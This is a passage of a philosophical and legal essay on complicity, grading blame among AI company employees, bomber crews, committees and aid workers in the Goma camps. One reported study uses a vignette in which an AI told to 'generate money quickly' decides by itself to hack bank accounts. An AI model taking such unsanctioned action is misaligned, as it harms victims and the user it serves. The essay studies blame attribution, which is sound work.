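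Taylor sent weapons and Lafarge sent money, but the executives here are accused mainly of making a request. A request can be substantial help if it gives an army a reason to attack. It would be weaker help if the army was going to seize the oil area anyway, which is why the dispute about the company's relationship with the government matters. It also matters what the company knew. A company that asks for guards and learns afterwards that soldiers have burned a village has made a terrible mistake, but if it asks again the next year, it can no longer claim to have misunderstood what the request would lead to.

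The prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. They also want the company to forfeit 1.4 billion kronor that they say it gained from the crimes, according to TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'*. The proposed terms follow rank, but they reflect only the prosecution's view, and it may lose the case.

Gauld suggests in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* that prosecutions of this kind could help to control companies that supply AI for war, because international law places few duties directly on companies. Such prosecutions would be slow. The investigation in Sweden took more than a decade to reach trial, and by the end of a similar case about an AI system, most of the staff who built it would have moved to other work.

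### Three workers at an AI company

Suppose an AI company sells a general-purpose model to the public. The interior ministry of a foreign country buys a special version, uses it to search private messages for members of a banned religious movement, and arrests and tortures them. A researcher trained the original model without knowing about the ministry. An engineer who had read reliable reports of the torture adapted the model for the ministry, adding a score for each person's probable faith. An administrator maintains the company's payroll system and has heard about the contract over lunch.

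| Test | Researcher | Engineer | Payroll administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial effect, with knowledge (Taylor) | Fails on knowledge | Meets it | Probably fails on effect |
| Specific direction (Perišić) | Fails | Probably meets it | Fails |
| Purpose of facilitating the crime (Rome Statute) | Fails | Disputable | Fails |
| Knowledge and help taken together (Taamneh) | Fails | Meets it | Fails |

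The engineer is the clearest accomplice. If the crime in question is torture, he might avoid meeting the purpose test by saying that he wanted a bonus and was sorry about the torture. But imprisoning people for their religion can itself be a crime against humanity, and the faith score's only function is to find those people, so he would have trouble claiming another purpose. Even if a court believed him, he could be guilty of contributing to a group's crime, because he knew what the ministry intended.

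The researcher's position changes if she learns about the ministry and then helps train the next model, knowing that the company will adapt it for the ministry too. Her work also arguably has a substantial effect, since the engineer can't adapt a model that nobody has trained. A court that followed Taylor could take the charge seriously, whereas one that followed Taamneh would probably stress that she was making a general product for millions of harmless users. The second answer seems the better legal rule, because otherwise one criminal customer would turn a whole research department into accomplices.

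In *Code of War*, Bechrakis argues that courts developed doctrines such as aiding and abetting without AI systems in mind, and should give more weight to design choices made long before the harm. This criticism is fair for the researcher, whose decisions may shape what every later user can do, but the existing tests work quite well for the engineer, who made a tool for a known wrongdoer. Bechrakis also describes Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Limits like these can protect people, but they are also evidence of foresight, because a company that forbids a use in its contracts can't later claim it never considered that use.

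The payroll administrator knows something, and her work is necessary in a sense, since the engineer would not stay without a salary. Hamilton, the partner of the burglar Welch, also did routine bookkeeping, and the court held her liable for a murder. But Welch's business consisted of theft, while the AI company, like Volkswagen, would need a payroll anyway. If the ministry became the company's only customer and everyone in the office knew what the model was for, the administrator's position would be much closer to Hamilton's.

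### Blame below the legal threshold

A person who falls short of these thresholds can still be to blame. The researcher who knows about the ministry and says nothing while training the next model is not as bad as the engineer, but she has done something wrong if she could easily have asked her managers to end the contract. The administrator may deserve a little blame for never mentioning what she had heard. It would still be absurd to call either of them a torturer's accomplice.

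A helper's legal liability also depends on what the principal does. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that in American civil law, a helper is liable only if someone actually commits the wrong. If a new government abolished the ministry's religious police before anyone used the adapted model, the engineer would have aided no crime. That luck would not make the engineer's decision any better, and the same is true of Gerhard Peters, whose Zyklon B may never have reached the gas chambers.

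People who do nothing also tend to fall below the thresholds. A hypothetical fourth employee reviews reports of misuse and can suspend accounts. She reads the ministry's searches, sees what they are for, and closes the report because the customer is important. Under Taamneh, a court might treat this as a failure to act rather than as substantial help. Morally, she is probably more to blame than the researcher, because she saw the evidence and it was her job to act on it.

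## Whether blame divides among many contributors: torturers, bombers and committees

The tests for accomplices determine who shares in a wrong, but not whether a person's blame depends on how many others share in it. Suppose the nine members of a company's committee vote to release a product they know is dangerous, and it kills someone. If sharing responsibility dilutes blame, each member deserves less blame than a manager who released the product alone, but if responsibility is undivided, each can deserve as much.

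### The case for dilution

If one farmer tips nine barrels of pesticide into a river and his neighbour tips in one, most people will blame the first farmer more for the dead fish. It seems natural that blame for a result should match the size of each person's contribution. Otherwise the neighbour would also be blamed for the harm caused by the other nine barrels.

On this argument, if ten farmers pour one barrel each, each causes a tenth of the damage. Blaming every one of them for all of it would mean assigning ten times as much blame in total as when one farmer pours all ten barrels, although the same fish die. Dilution also explains why people are reluctant to treat a minor employee of a guilty company like its chief executive.

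But if blame is proportional to contribution, a murder can happen without anyone being significantly to blame. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* describes a case in which you kill your rival by recruiting a million people to each drop one grain of sand into the pit where he is lying. A supporter of dilution can rightly reply that you did much more than drop a grain, since you organised the killing. But that still leaves the million helpers with almost no blame, although each of them came to bury a man alive.

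### Parfit's harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. Each torturer turns a switch on a machine a thousand times. A single turn increases the pain too little for the victim to notice, but after a thousand turns the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

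Parfit thought that an act with no noticeable effect on anybody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm. If an act could be wrong only when it had a noticeable effect on somebody, none of these torturers would be doing anything wrong, which he thought was plainly a mistake.

That conclusion is hard to resist, but it doesn't refute dilution. A supporter can give each torturer a thousandth of the blame for each of a thousand victims, which adds up to the blame for torturing one person, the same as under the old method. The totals match only because there are as many victims as torturers. If a thousand people tortured one man in this way, each would have a thousandth of the blame under dilution and could think of his part as a minor offence.

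Parfit attacked the idea of shares with a different example. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while a fifth person takes your place. On what Parfit called the share-of-the-total view, standing on the platform counts as saving 25 lives, which is more than ten, so you should do that. But then the ten other people die, even though the miners would have been saved without you.

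The example is about what to do, so someone could accept it and still divide praise and blame into shares afterwards. But it would be strange to judge people on a scale that gives more credit for the choice that lets ten people die.

### Why blame does not have to add up

Robert Nozick remarked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility is not a bucket in which less remains once some has been handed out. A hired killer, for example, is no less guilty because the man who paid him is also guilty. Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that when several people bring about a harm together, each can be fully responsible for it without being solely responsible.

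The "pie fallacy" is Alex Kaiserman's name for the opposite assumption, that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided among the people responsible. Kaiserman thinks how responsible someone is depends on facts about that person, the outcome and how the two are related, not on how responsible anyone else is.

A critic can keep the sensible part of dilution by considering how much a person did, without counting how many others did the same. The neighbour poured only one barrel, and that may be a good reason to blame him less than the farmer who poured nine. But his "tenth of the damage" would shrink whenever another farmer added a barrel, even though he had done nothing more or less himself.

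The complaint about ten times as much blame is no longer convincing either. Ten farmers who each decide to poison a river have made ten bad decisions, so it is not surprising if they deserve more blame in total than one farmer, and none of them is treated unfairly.

Compensation is different because the victim has lost a definite amount. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain two American rules with a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1 percent at fault, one defendant 1 percent and another 98 percent. Under proportionate liability, the first defendant pays only $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from that defendant, which helps if the other has no money, but can't collect it twice.

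Punishment has no such limit. Kaiserman notes in *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021) that an English statute of 1861 makes helpers punishable as principals, as does American federal law. Imprisoning one helper does not reduce the sentence a judge can give the next. Kaiserman wants to abandon accomplice liability, so one can reject the idea that blame is a fixed pie without thinking that helpers and principals are equally to blame.

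### Kutz and the bomber crews over Dresden

In February 1945 more than a thousand British and American bombers attacked Dresden and started a firestorm that killed about 25,000 people. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz used the raid as an example of a harm to which no individual made a difference. The city would still have burned if any one plane had turned back. If people are to blame only for the difference they make, none of the several thousand airmen was to blame. The example assumes that the raid was wrong, which some people dispute.

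Kutz based the airmen's accountability on what they intended. Each airman had what Kutz called a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. The navigator who found the city and the gunner who dropped no bombs both meant to contribute to the raid, so on Kutz's account each is accountable for what they did together, regardless of how much difference he made. The account also covers the torturers and the people with the grains of sand.

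Taking part in a bombing doesn't determine how much blame each participant deserves. The gunner and the commander who chose the target both took part, but the gunner flew under orders and probably knew much less about what the bombs were meant to do. To compare their blame, we need to know what each man knew, what he could decide and what he risked by refusing.

Kutz's account also works less well when the group is not trying to cause the harm. The crews over Dresden were there to burn a city, whereas people who release an AI model are usually trying to make a useful product, and any injury it causes is a side effect. They took part in the release intentionally, but their blame for the injury depends mainly on what they knew of the risk. The account fits an AI company much better if several employees agree to hide a failed test, because the concealment is then what they are doing together.

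Like the Rome Statute's purpose test, it does not easily cover a supplier such as Bruno Tesch, whose knowledge is a better reason to blame him.

### Scoring a committee vote

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a formula for each contributor's degree of responsibility for an outcome. It is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's choice alone. Someone who did not cause the outcome scores 0.

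Suppose that a nine-member committee approves a release 9–0. Four other members would have to switch sides, making the vote 5–4, before any one supporter could block the release by switching too. So k is 4 and each member scores 1/5. If the original vote was 5–4, k is 0 and each supporter scores 1.

| Vote | Other votes that must change (k) | Score of each supporter | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
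| 9–0 | 4 | 1/5 | 1.8 |
| 8–1 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 7–2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.3 |
| 6–3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 5–4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The scores add up to different totals in different votes, so the formula does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility. It still dilutes responsibility. If the four opponents give in and vote yes, the scores of the five original supporters fall from 1 to 1/5, although these five have done nothing differently. A chairman could lower his own score by bullying the opponents into a unanimous vote.

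Chockler and Halpern are computer scientists, and one use of their formula is to find the parts of a system that have no backup. For that purpose, a part should score lower when others could do its job. They were not trying to measure moral blame. They deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and acknowledged that both seem necessary for moral questions.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and considers some variants. One variant halves the score for every change needed, so each member gets 1/16 after a 9–0 vote, which makes the odd result worse.

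Other variants deal with unequal power. In one of Halpern's examples, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. They could be a chief executive and a head of research who both vote yes. If each must cast all their votes the same way, the chief executive scores 1 and the head of research scores 0. If they may split their votes, the head of research scores 1/2, and would still score 1/2 with a single vote against the chief executive's thousand. If the score takes into account how many of the possible ways of splitting the eight votes would make the head of research pivotal, it falls to 3/8. Halpern leaves open which variant would suit the law.

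*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the formula for ignoring some differences in power. Suppose a release is stopped only if the safety lead and at least one of two engineers object, and all three let it go ahead. Each would have needed one other person to object too, so all three score 1/2, even though nobody can stop the release without the safety lead. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, which takes into account every group in which a person could matter. Here it gives the safety lead 2/3 and each engineer 1/6.

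That ranking is more plausible, but the shares now add up to one, so a fixed total of blame is again being divided among the contributors. If the company hires a third engineer with the same power, the share of each of the first two falls from 1/6 to 1/12, even though they are no less to blame for keeping quiet than before.

### Blame given what a person believed

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the average of the person's responsibility scores across the situations he or she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That man has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

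This definition removes some of the luck from the committee case. Suppose a member votes yes, thinking that a 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote are equally likely. Her degree of blame is half of 1 plus half of 1/5, or 0.6, even if the vote turns out to be unanimous.

But the definition only partly avoids the odd result. If she is certain beforehand that everyone will vote yes, her degree of blame is 1/5, the same as her responsibility score. Members of many committees know how a vote will go, and being sure of her colleagues' support does not make a member's vote for a release she knows to be dangerous any better.

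The firing squad raises a similar doubt about dividing blame. A tenth fairly measures each marksman's risk of firing the fatal shot. But if the killing was wrong, all ten men joined in it willingly, and if blame were divided equally, adding another ninety would reduce each man's share to a hundredth.

The definition is more useful for judging ignorance, because it can use either what a person believed or what they should have believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor has no blame if judged by his own beliefs, but his blame is high if he should have read the medical literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. A committee member who votes without opening the test report is in the same position. Her blame depends much more on what she believed, or should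 have believed, about the product than on what she believed about the vote.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Committee members can say that the others voted the same way. Employees more often say that if they had refused, the company would have found somebody else. Thompson, in his work on the problem of many hands, answered that this excuse would also clear every possible replacement.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Suzy is the only cause. Her responsibility is 1 if the model includes the possibility that Billy, who has perfect aim, misses, and 1/2 if it does not. So whether Billy's throw halves Suzy's responsibility depends on a technical decision about which hypothetical situations to allow. That seems a poor basis for an excuse, because Billy's throw does not make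 Suzy less to blame for breaking the bottle.

The excuse that someone else would have done the job is often exaggerated. A replacement may take months to learn it, do it worse, or refuse too. An employee who relies on this excuse should be able to say who would have taken over and how soon.

When the claim is true, it affects what resigning would achieve. It can be a reason to stay. A tester might reasonably keep her job if she runs the difficult tests and her successor would skip them. But it can also be a reason to leave. In Parfit's mining example, you are free to save ten people elsewhere because a fifth person will take your place. An engineer who is certain a harmful project will go on without her can't also say that it needs her, and she might do more good in another job.

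A company's rules can also make its employees look powerless. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for an outcome only if the person could have prevented it whatever the others did. In one of their examples, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both pollute, each is responsible, because either could have saved the fish by stopping.

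In another example, a state will spare a prisoner only if the clemency board and the governor both support it. Neither does, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible on this definition. That is hard to accept as a moral verdict, since both refused to do their part in saving him.

An AI company can create either situation. If the head of safety and the head of product must both approve a release, either can stop it alone. If it takes objections from both to stop one, each can say afterwards that objecting alone would have been useless. A critic should still ask why neither objected, and who chose a rule that made it so easy for both to keep quiet.

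### How people divide blame in experiments

Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested how people share out responsibility in *Spreading the Blame* (2010). Participants played repeated rounds of a game with three artificial teammates, in which everyone counted the triangles in complicated diagrams. The game had three versions, each with a different rule for combining the individual answers into a team result. After every round, participants rated how responsible each player was. Their ratings depended on the rule as well as on how well each player had counted, and the Chockler–Halpern formula predicted them better than the other models tested.

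Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, concludes that the formula captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Halpern is more cautious, because later research suggested that people also consider how many ways a person could have become pivotal. Miscounting triangles isn't a moral wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people blame someone for a deliberate wrong.

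In everyday life, too, a person can be pivotal to an outcome without being blamed for it. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, begin with Bobby McDonald, a council candidate in Kentucky who tied with his opponent on 669 votes. His wife had called him ten minutes before the polls closed to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. He did not blame her, although her vote would have won him the seat.

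Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. In some versions the user orders the hacking, and in others he only asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it decides to hack. Some versions also mention the AI's developer. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total. About 55 people read each of the two versions in the table with only the user and one AI system, and about 80 read each of the others.

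| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| User orders it; developer knew the AI could plan attacks on banks | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User only asks for money | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| User only asks for money; developer did not test the AI properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User only asks for money; story describes the AI as two components | 28 | 70 and 79 | Not mentioned |

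When the user only asked for money, mentioning a careless developer reduced the user's average blame from 50 to 36. The version with the developer also said that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him. His blame fell further, to 28, when the story described the AI as a language model and a separate tool that carried out the model's plans. He had done nothing differently, so the participants seem to have made something like Kaiserman's mistake.

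The drop from 50 to 36 was only just statistically significant, but the evidence for the drop to 28 was much stronger. When the user ordered the hacking, his blame stayed at 87 or 88 with or without the developer. Perhaps people blame someone who meant no harm less when others are involved, but don't do the same for an obvious culprit.

In one story, the developer found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer failed to test the AI adequately. Surprisingly, participants blamed the two developers about equally, although the mental-state ladder would place the first higher. The first story also included a malicious user, which may have affected the comparison. Because each story treated the developer as a single party, the study doesn't show how people would divide blame between an engineer and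 a chief executive.

Working with an AI can also increase the responsibility that people assign to a human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies, each with roughly 300 or 600 participants, about mistakes and misconduct in a bank's lending team. Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to a person who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the AI had less freedom to choose. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, by contrast, when the user only asked for money, the AI had clearly chosen the crime by itself. The lending studies were not preregistered, and they looked at an AI's colleagues, not its developers.

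Nguyen and Xu's team asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping or the loss of a company's data, and to divide 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. In the main analysis, 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the 100 percent again among the other three.

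One juror had given the victim 10 percent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the juror gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45. The victim had done nothing more, but would now lose a quarter of any compensation under a rule that reduces it by the victim's share of fault. In 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share. That figure includes jurors who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the victim or the user in 27 percent of those judgments.

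Jurors have to divide fault into percentages to settle how much of the damages each party pays. A company investigating its own failed release does not have to divide blame this way. It can grade each person separately, so that finding another culprit does not reduce the blame given to those it has already found.

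## Aid workers in the Goma camps: a formula for grading complicity

An investigator who grades each person separately still has to combine what that person knew, did and wanted into one judgement. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin propose a formula for doing this. They define complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits, so they count many people whom a court would not treat as accomplices. One of their main examples is the aid that organisations gave to refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide.

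### Why some aid workers left and others stayed

From April to July 1994, Hutu extremists organised the murder of between 800,000 and a million people in Rwanda, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A mainly Tutsi rebel army then took power. The defeated leaders and soldiers fled abroad with hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians, some of whom they had threatened. In July cholera broke out in the camps around Goma, in Zaire, and aid organisations rushed to treat it.

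Once the epidemic was under control, the aid workers had to face the fact that killers were running the camps. Binet's MSF case study, *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (2026), describes how the camp leaders diverted aid, threatened refugees who wanted to go home and prepared to reconquer Rwanda. Aid organisations had strengthened these leaders by using them as intermediaries. At Benaco camp in Tanzania, the leaders drew up the food distribution lists, put the population at 340,000 and kept much of the food. MSF's vaccination lists showed that this figure was greatly exaggerated. Lepora and Goodin add that when UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, hired 300 people with police powers to improve security, it let the camp leaders choose them.

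In November 1994 the organisations in Zaire asked the UN Security Council to send police to separate the killers from the other refugees, but none came. The French section of MSF left Zaire that month and Tanzania in December. It argued that the medical emergency was over and that a humanitarian organisation has no mandate except the one it gives itself. By staying, it would have made the killers look legitimate and increased their power over the refugees. The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* reports another reason, that the refugees in Tanzania were eating better than the local people, with 2 to 4 percent malnourished compared with about 7 percent of Tanzanians.

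The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because they thought the refugees still needed them and there were still untried ways to break the leaders' control. The Belgians worked to loosen the leaders' hold on the aid, while the Dutch collected evidence that might persuade governments to act. The situation did not improve, and in July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave too, ending their programmes at the end of the year.

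### What the formula measures

Lepora and Goodin grade a helper's complicity on four factors: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the helper is for their own act, how much they contributed to the wrong, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

Badness concerns the wrong itself, not the guilt of the person who commits it. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Jim shoots a woman because Sam has threatened to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. The shooting is worse than the threat, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. In the camps, the principal wrong was the use of refugees as a human shield for the people who had carried out the genocide. The aid workers did not contribute to the genocide itself.

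A helper's responsibility is zero unless they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that what they were contributing to was wrong.

The extent of the contribution has six parts.

| Part | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How likely the wrong is to depend on the act | The militias could not have hidden among civilians if UNHCR had kept them out of the camps |
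| Proximity | How few choices and chances separate the act from the wrong | Handing food to a camp leader is closer than raising money in Paris |
| Irreversibility | Whether the effects can still be undone | An organisation can stop food deliveries, but nobody could revoke refugee status once a killer had it |
| Timing | Whether the act came before or after the wrong | Forgiving one abuse counts if it encourages the next |
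| Planning role | Whether the person made the plan or followed it | The militia leaders planned the abuse, and the aid organisations did not |
| Responsiveness | How far the person adapts to make the plan succeed | A driver who finds a way round a roadblock is more responsive than one who turns back |

Centrality is the only part of the formula with its own calculation. Lepora and Goodin list the ways the wrong might happen, assign each a probability, and add up the probabilities of those for which the act would be necessary. Suppose the militias could keep control by stealing food (probability 0.6), with money from abroad (0.3) or by fear alone (0.1). If food deliveries are necessary only for the first, their centrality is 0.6. The size of the contribution also matters.

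Lepora and Goodin calculate how essential a contribution is from what people could have expected beforehand. A back-up assassin who never has to fire has still made a potentially essential contribution, because the first assassin's gun might have jammed.

A helper can share the wrongdoer's purpose to a greater or lesser degree, and can be complicit without sharing it at all. Lepora and Goodin imagine a doctor who prescribes drugs for a woman to give her husband secretly, so that he will sleep while she meets her lover. The doctor knows her plan but only wants her money, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing is enough to make the doctor complicit. Their scale therefore also covers Bruno Tesch, the supplier of Zyklon B, whom Kutz's account does not easily cover.

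### Why some terms multiply and another is added

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula as:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The formula multiplies everything else by responsibility, so a helper with none gets no blame, however terrible the wrong. It also multiplies badness by contribution, because each affects how much the other matters. Someone who does most of the work for a petty theft has not done anything very serious, and someone whose help to a murderer was almost useless gets a low score for that help.

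The formula adds shared purpose to the other factors, so wanting the wrong to happen raises a helper's score, but a helper who doesn't want it can still be complicit. If the formula multiplied by shared purpose instead, the doctor who only wanted money would score zero.

The added term for shared purpose is flawed, though, because it ignores badness. A man who wholeheartedly wants his friend to dodge a bus fare has the same amount added to his score as one who wholeheartedly wants his friend to commit murder. Multiplying shared purpose by badness as well would fix this.

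The formula has a less obvious problem when someone under threat would have helped anyway, like the plant manager who is delighted to receive forced workers. If the threat reduces his voluntariness to zero, his delight has no effect on the result. It would be better to say that he acted voluntarily, since the threat was not why he did it. We have to make that judgement ourselves, and the formula's result depends on getting it right.

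### Three people in one camp

This example uses invented scores, with badness and shared purpose running from 0 to 10, and responsibility and contribution from 0 to 1. A camp doctor treats refugees, which helps to keep the camp running and makes its leaders look a little more respectable. A logistics chief delivers food according to lists that he knows are false. A militia leader steals the food and uses the refugees as a shield.

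| | Badness | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp doctor | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Logistics chief | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Militia leader | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 18 |

Strictly, the militia leader should not be in the table, because Lepora and Goodin designed the formula for helpers and he commits the wrong himself. In their précis of the book (2017), they hold that people who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility for it, so the number of other militia leaders would not reduce his blame. His row shows what the formula would give a helper with the highest possible scores for everything except badness.

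Helpers can be hard to distinguish from principals. In the online summary, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm only contributes to its later misuse, but consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are principals. The judgment about the consultants seems too hasty. Zaire's government let the militias bring heavy weapons across its border, but Lepora and Goodin still classify it as a collaborator rather than a principal, because it did not itself use anyone as a shield. The consultants could likewise be very much to blame without being principals.

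Changing one score can reverse the order of the doctor and the logistics chief. If the logistics chief did not know that the lists were false, and could not have found out, his responsibility falls to 0 and so does his blame. The doctor is then more to blame than he is, although he still delivered the food. The order also reverses if he knows about the lists but the doctor has some sympathy for the militia's cause. If we score that sympathy as 4 for shared purpose, her total rises to 4.8, which is more than his.

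The formula has no term for the duties of a person's job. Lepora and Goodin treat these as a separate reason for increasing blame, so a lifeguard who ignores someone drowning is more to blame than an ordinary swimmer who does the same. If checking the lists was the logistics chief's job, a score of 4 understates his blame. The formula also understates the blame of UNHCR, which was supposed to deny refugee status to war criminals.

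### Ignorance that is a person's own fault

Lepora and Goodin treat a helper as knowing anything that they could and should have found out, meaning anything that was possible to find out and worth the time and effort. Otherwise, zero knowledge would be a dangerous excuse, because people could get it by not looking.

Nicolas de Torrenté, an MSF administrator, was at Benaco when the refugees arrived at the end of April 1994. He told Binet that he had read about the genocide and noticed how well organised the refugees were, but had not realised that their leaders were killers. He shook hands with the mayor of Rusomo, a notorious killer. His team of 35 or 40 people was trying to prevent an epidemic in a camp of about 150,000, so it seems harsh to say that he should have investigated the refugees' leaders in the first week.

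Ignorance was much harder to excuse by the middle of June. *Le Monde* had reported that there were murderers among the refugees in Tanzania, and that UNHCR was paying local officials whom survivors had accused. Jean-Hervé Bradol, an MSF manager in France, recalled that he and his colleagues told the team to look at who held power in the camps a few weeks after they opened. He said the staff were too absorbed in saving lives to discuss it. Anyone who heard that warning could and should have known, even if they were still too busy to think about it.

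A culpably ignorant person is therefore still partly to blame, but the rule is too harsh if it gives a careless person the same score as one who knew. On the mental-state ladder, the logistics chief who never compared the lists is negligent, while a colleague who compared them and said nothing acted knowingly. Lepora and Goodin allow that responsibility may come in degrees, so a critic can score the careless chief's responsibility at 0.5, which would halve his blame from 4 to 2.

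The word "could" also leaves a loophole. Suppose the chief had told his field staff in May to stop sending him reports about the camp leaders. By July he might have no way of learning what happened to the food, and the formula would give him no responsibility for July's deliveries. The remedy is to judge his May instruction as well. When he gave it, he could have foreseen that it would keep him from discovering abuses, so he is to blame for the later deliveries because of it.

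### Are the numbers false precision?

The scores look more exact than they are. The summary gives no upper limit for shared purpose, and the choice of limit can change the ranking. If we measured shared purpose from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, the doctor's moderate sympathy would score 2, her total would be 2.8, and she would rank as less to blame than the logistics chief. The summary also gives no rule for combining the six parts of a contribution.

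But some results don't depend on the choice of numbers. In the original table, the logistics chief scores at least as high as the doctor on every factor and higher on one, so he ranks as more complicit on any reasonable scale. The ranking would be less certain if he had contributed more but she had been more sympathetic to the militia. Anyone ranking them would then have to decide which factor matters more, and the formula at least makes that decision visible.

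The publisher of Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* calls the formula a "decision heuristic", meaning a rough aid to judgement. Hugo Slim, reviewing the book, found the framework "a bit clunky" but expected it to help people think through their situation. An inquiry could use the factors as a list of questions, but it should not publish a finding that one employee scored 4.8 for blame and another 4.

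### Complicit, but right to stay

Lepora and Goodin's book begins with a question that a young soldier asked Lepora after she gave a talk on health in a poor country at war. He wanted to know whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer could reduce the harm to his victims, but she wondered whether it also made her complicit in the rapes.

For Lepora and Goodin, finding that someone was complicit only establishes that they have "a case to answer". They call the blame that the formula measures *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against the person but other considerations may outweigh it. Contributing to wrongdoing is bad in itself, but it can be right overall if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Slim gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust.

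The formula has no term for the good a helper does. The camp doctor would score 0.8 whether she saved a hundred children from cholera or spent her days selling the clinic's medicines. If staying was the best thing she could do, it would be odd to blame her for it. Her score is better understood as the amount she has to justify, and if she can justify it, she deserves no blame.

Being justified is different from having an excuse. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that people deciding what to do want to know whether an act would be justified, not merely whether others would excuse it. A doctor who stayed because a militiaman threatened to shoot her has an excuse, even if leaving would have been better, but one who stayed to treat cholera when she could safely have left needs a justification.

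Lepora and Goodin think that the medical and logistical help at the height of the epidemic was justified, and that organisations did not have to refuse it to avoid contributing to wrongdoing. At other times the harm done by contributing may outweigh the good, and then an organisation should not intervene. Slim notes that some people will find this too focused on consequences. The French section, for example, objected to lending its name to killers as well as to feeding them. It did not leave people to die of cholera, and one can share its objection while thinking it would have been a poor reason to do so.

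Another worry is that anyone who wants to keep a job can invent a greater good to justify staying. Lepora and Goodin judge a helper by the consequences that could be expected, so good intentions are not enough. A person who appeals to a greater good should also have looked for a less harmful way to achieve it. Feeding the refugees may have been right, but accepting false lists would need its own justification if aid workers could have counted the refugees themselves.

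By the end of 1994 both sides in MSF had a reasonable case. The French section's decision to leave in protest was easier to defend because other organisations remained to treat the refugees. The sections that stayed could defend themselves as long as they had a realistic chance of weakening the camp leaders or were providing care that nobody else would. The Belgian and Dutch sections spent months trying to change the camps before they decided to go. If they had stayed for years without results, they could no longer have justified staying by what they hoped to achieve.

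## How the cost of refusing reduces blame: Dražen Erdemović and Jacob Coxon

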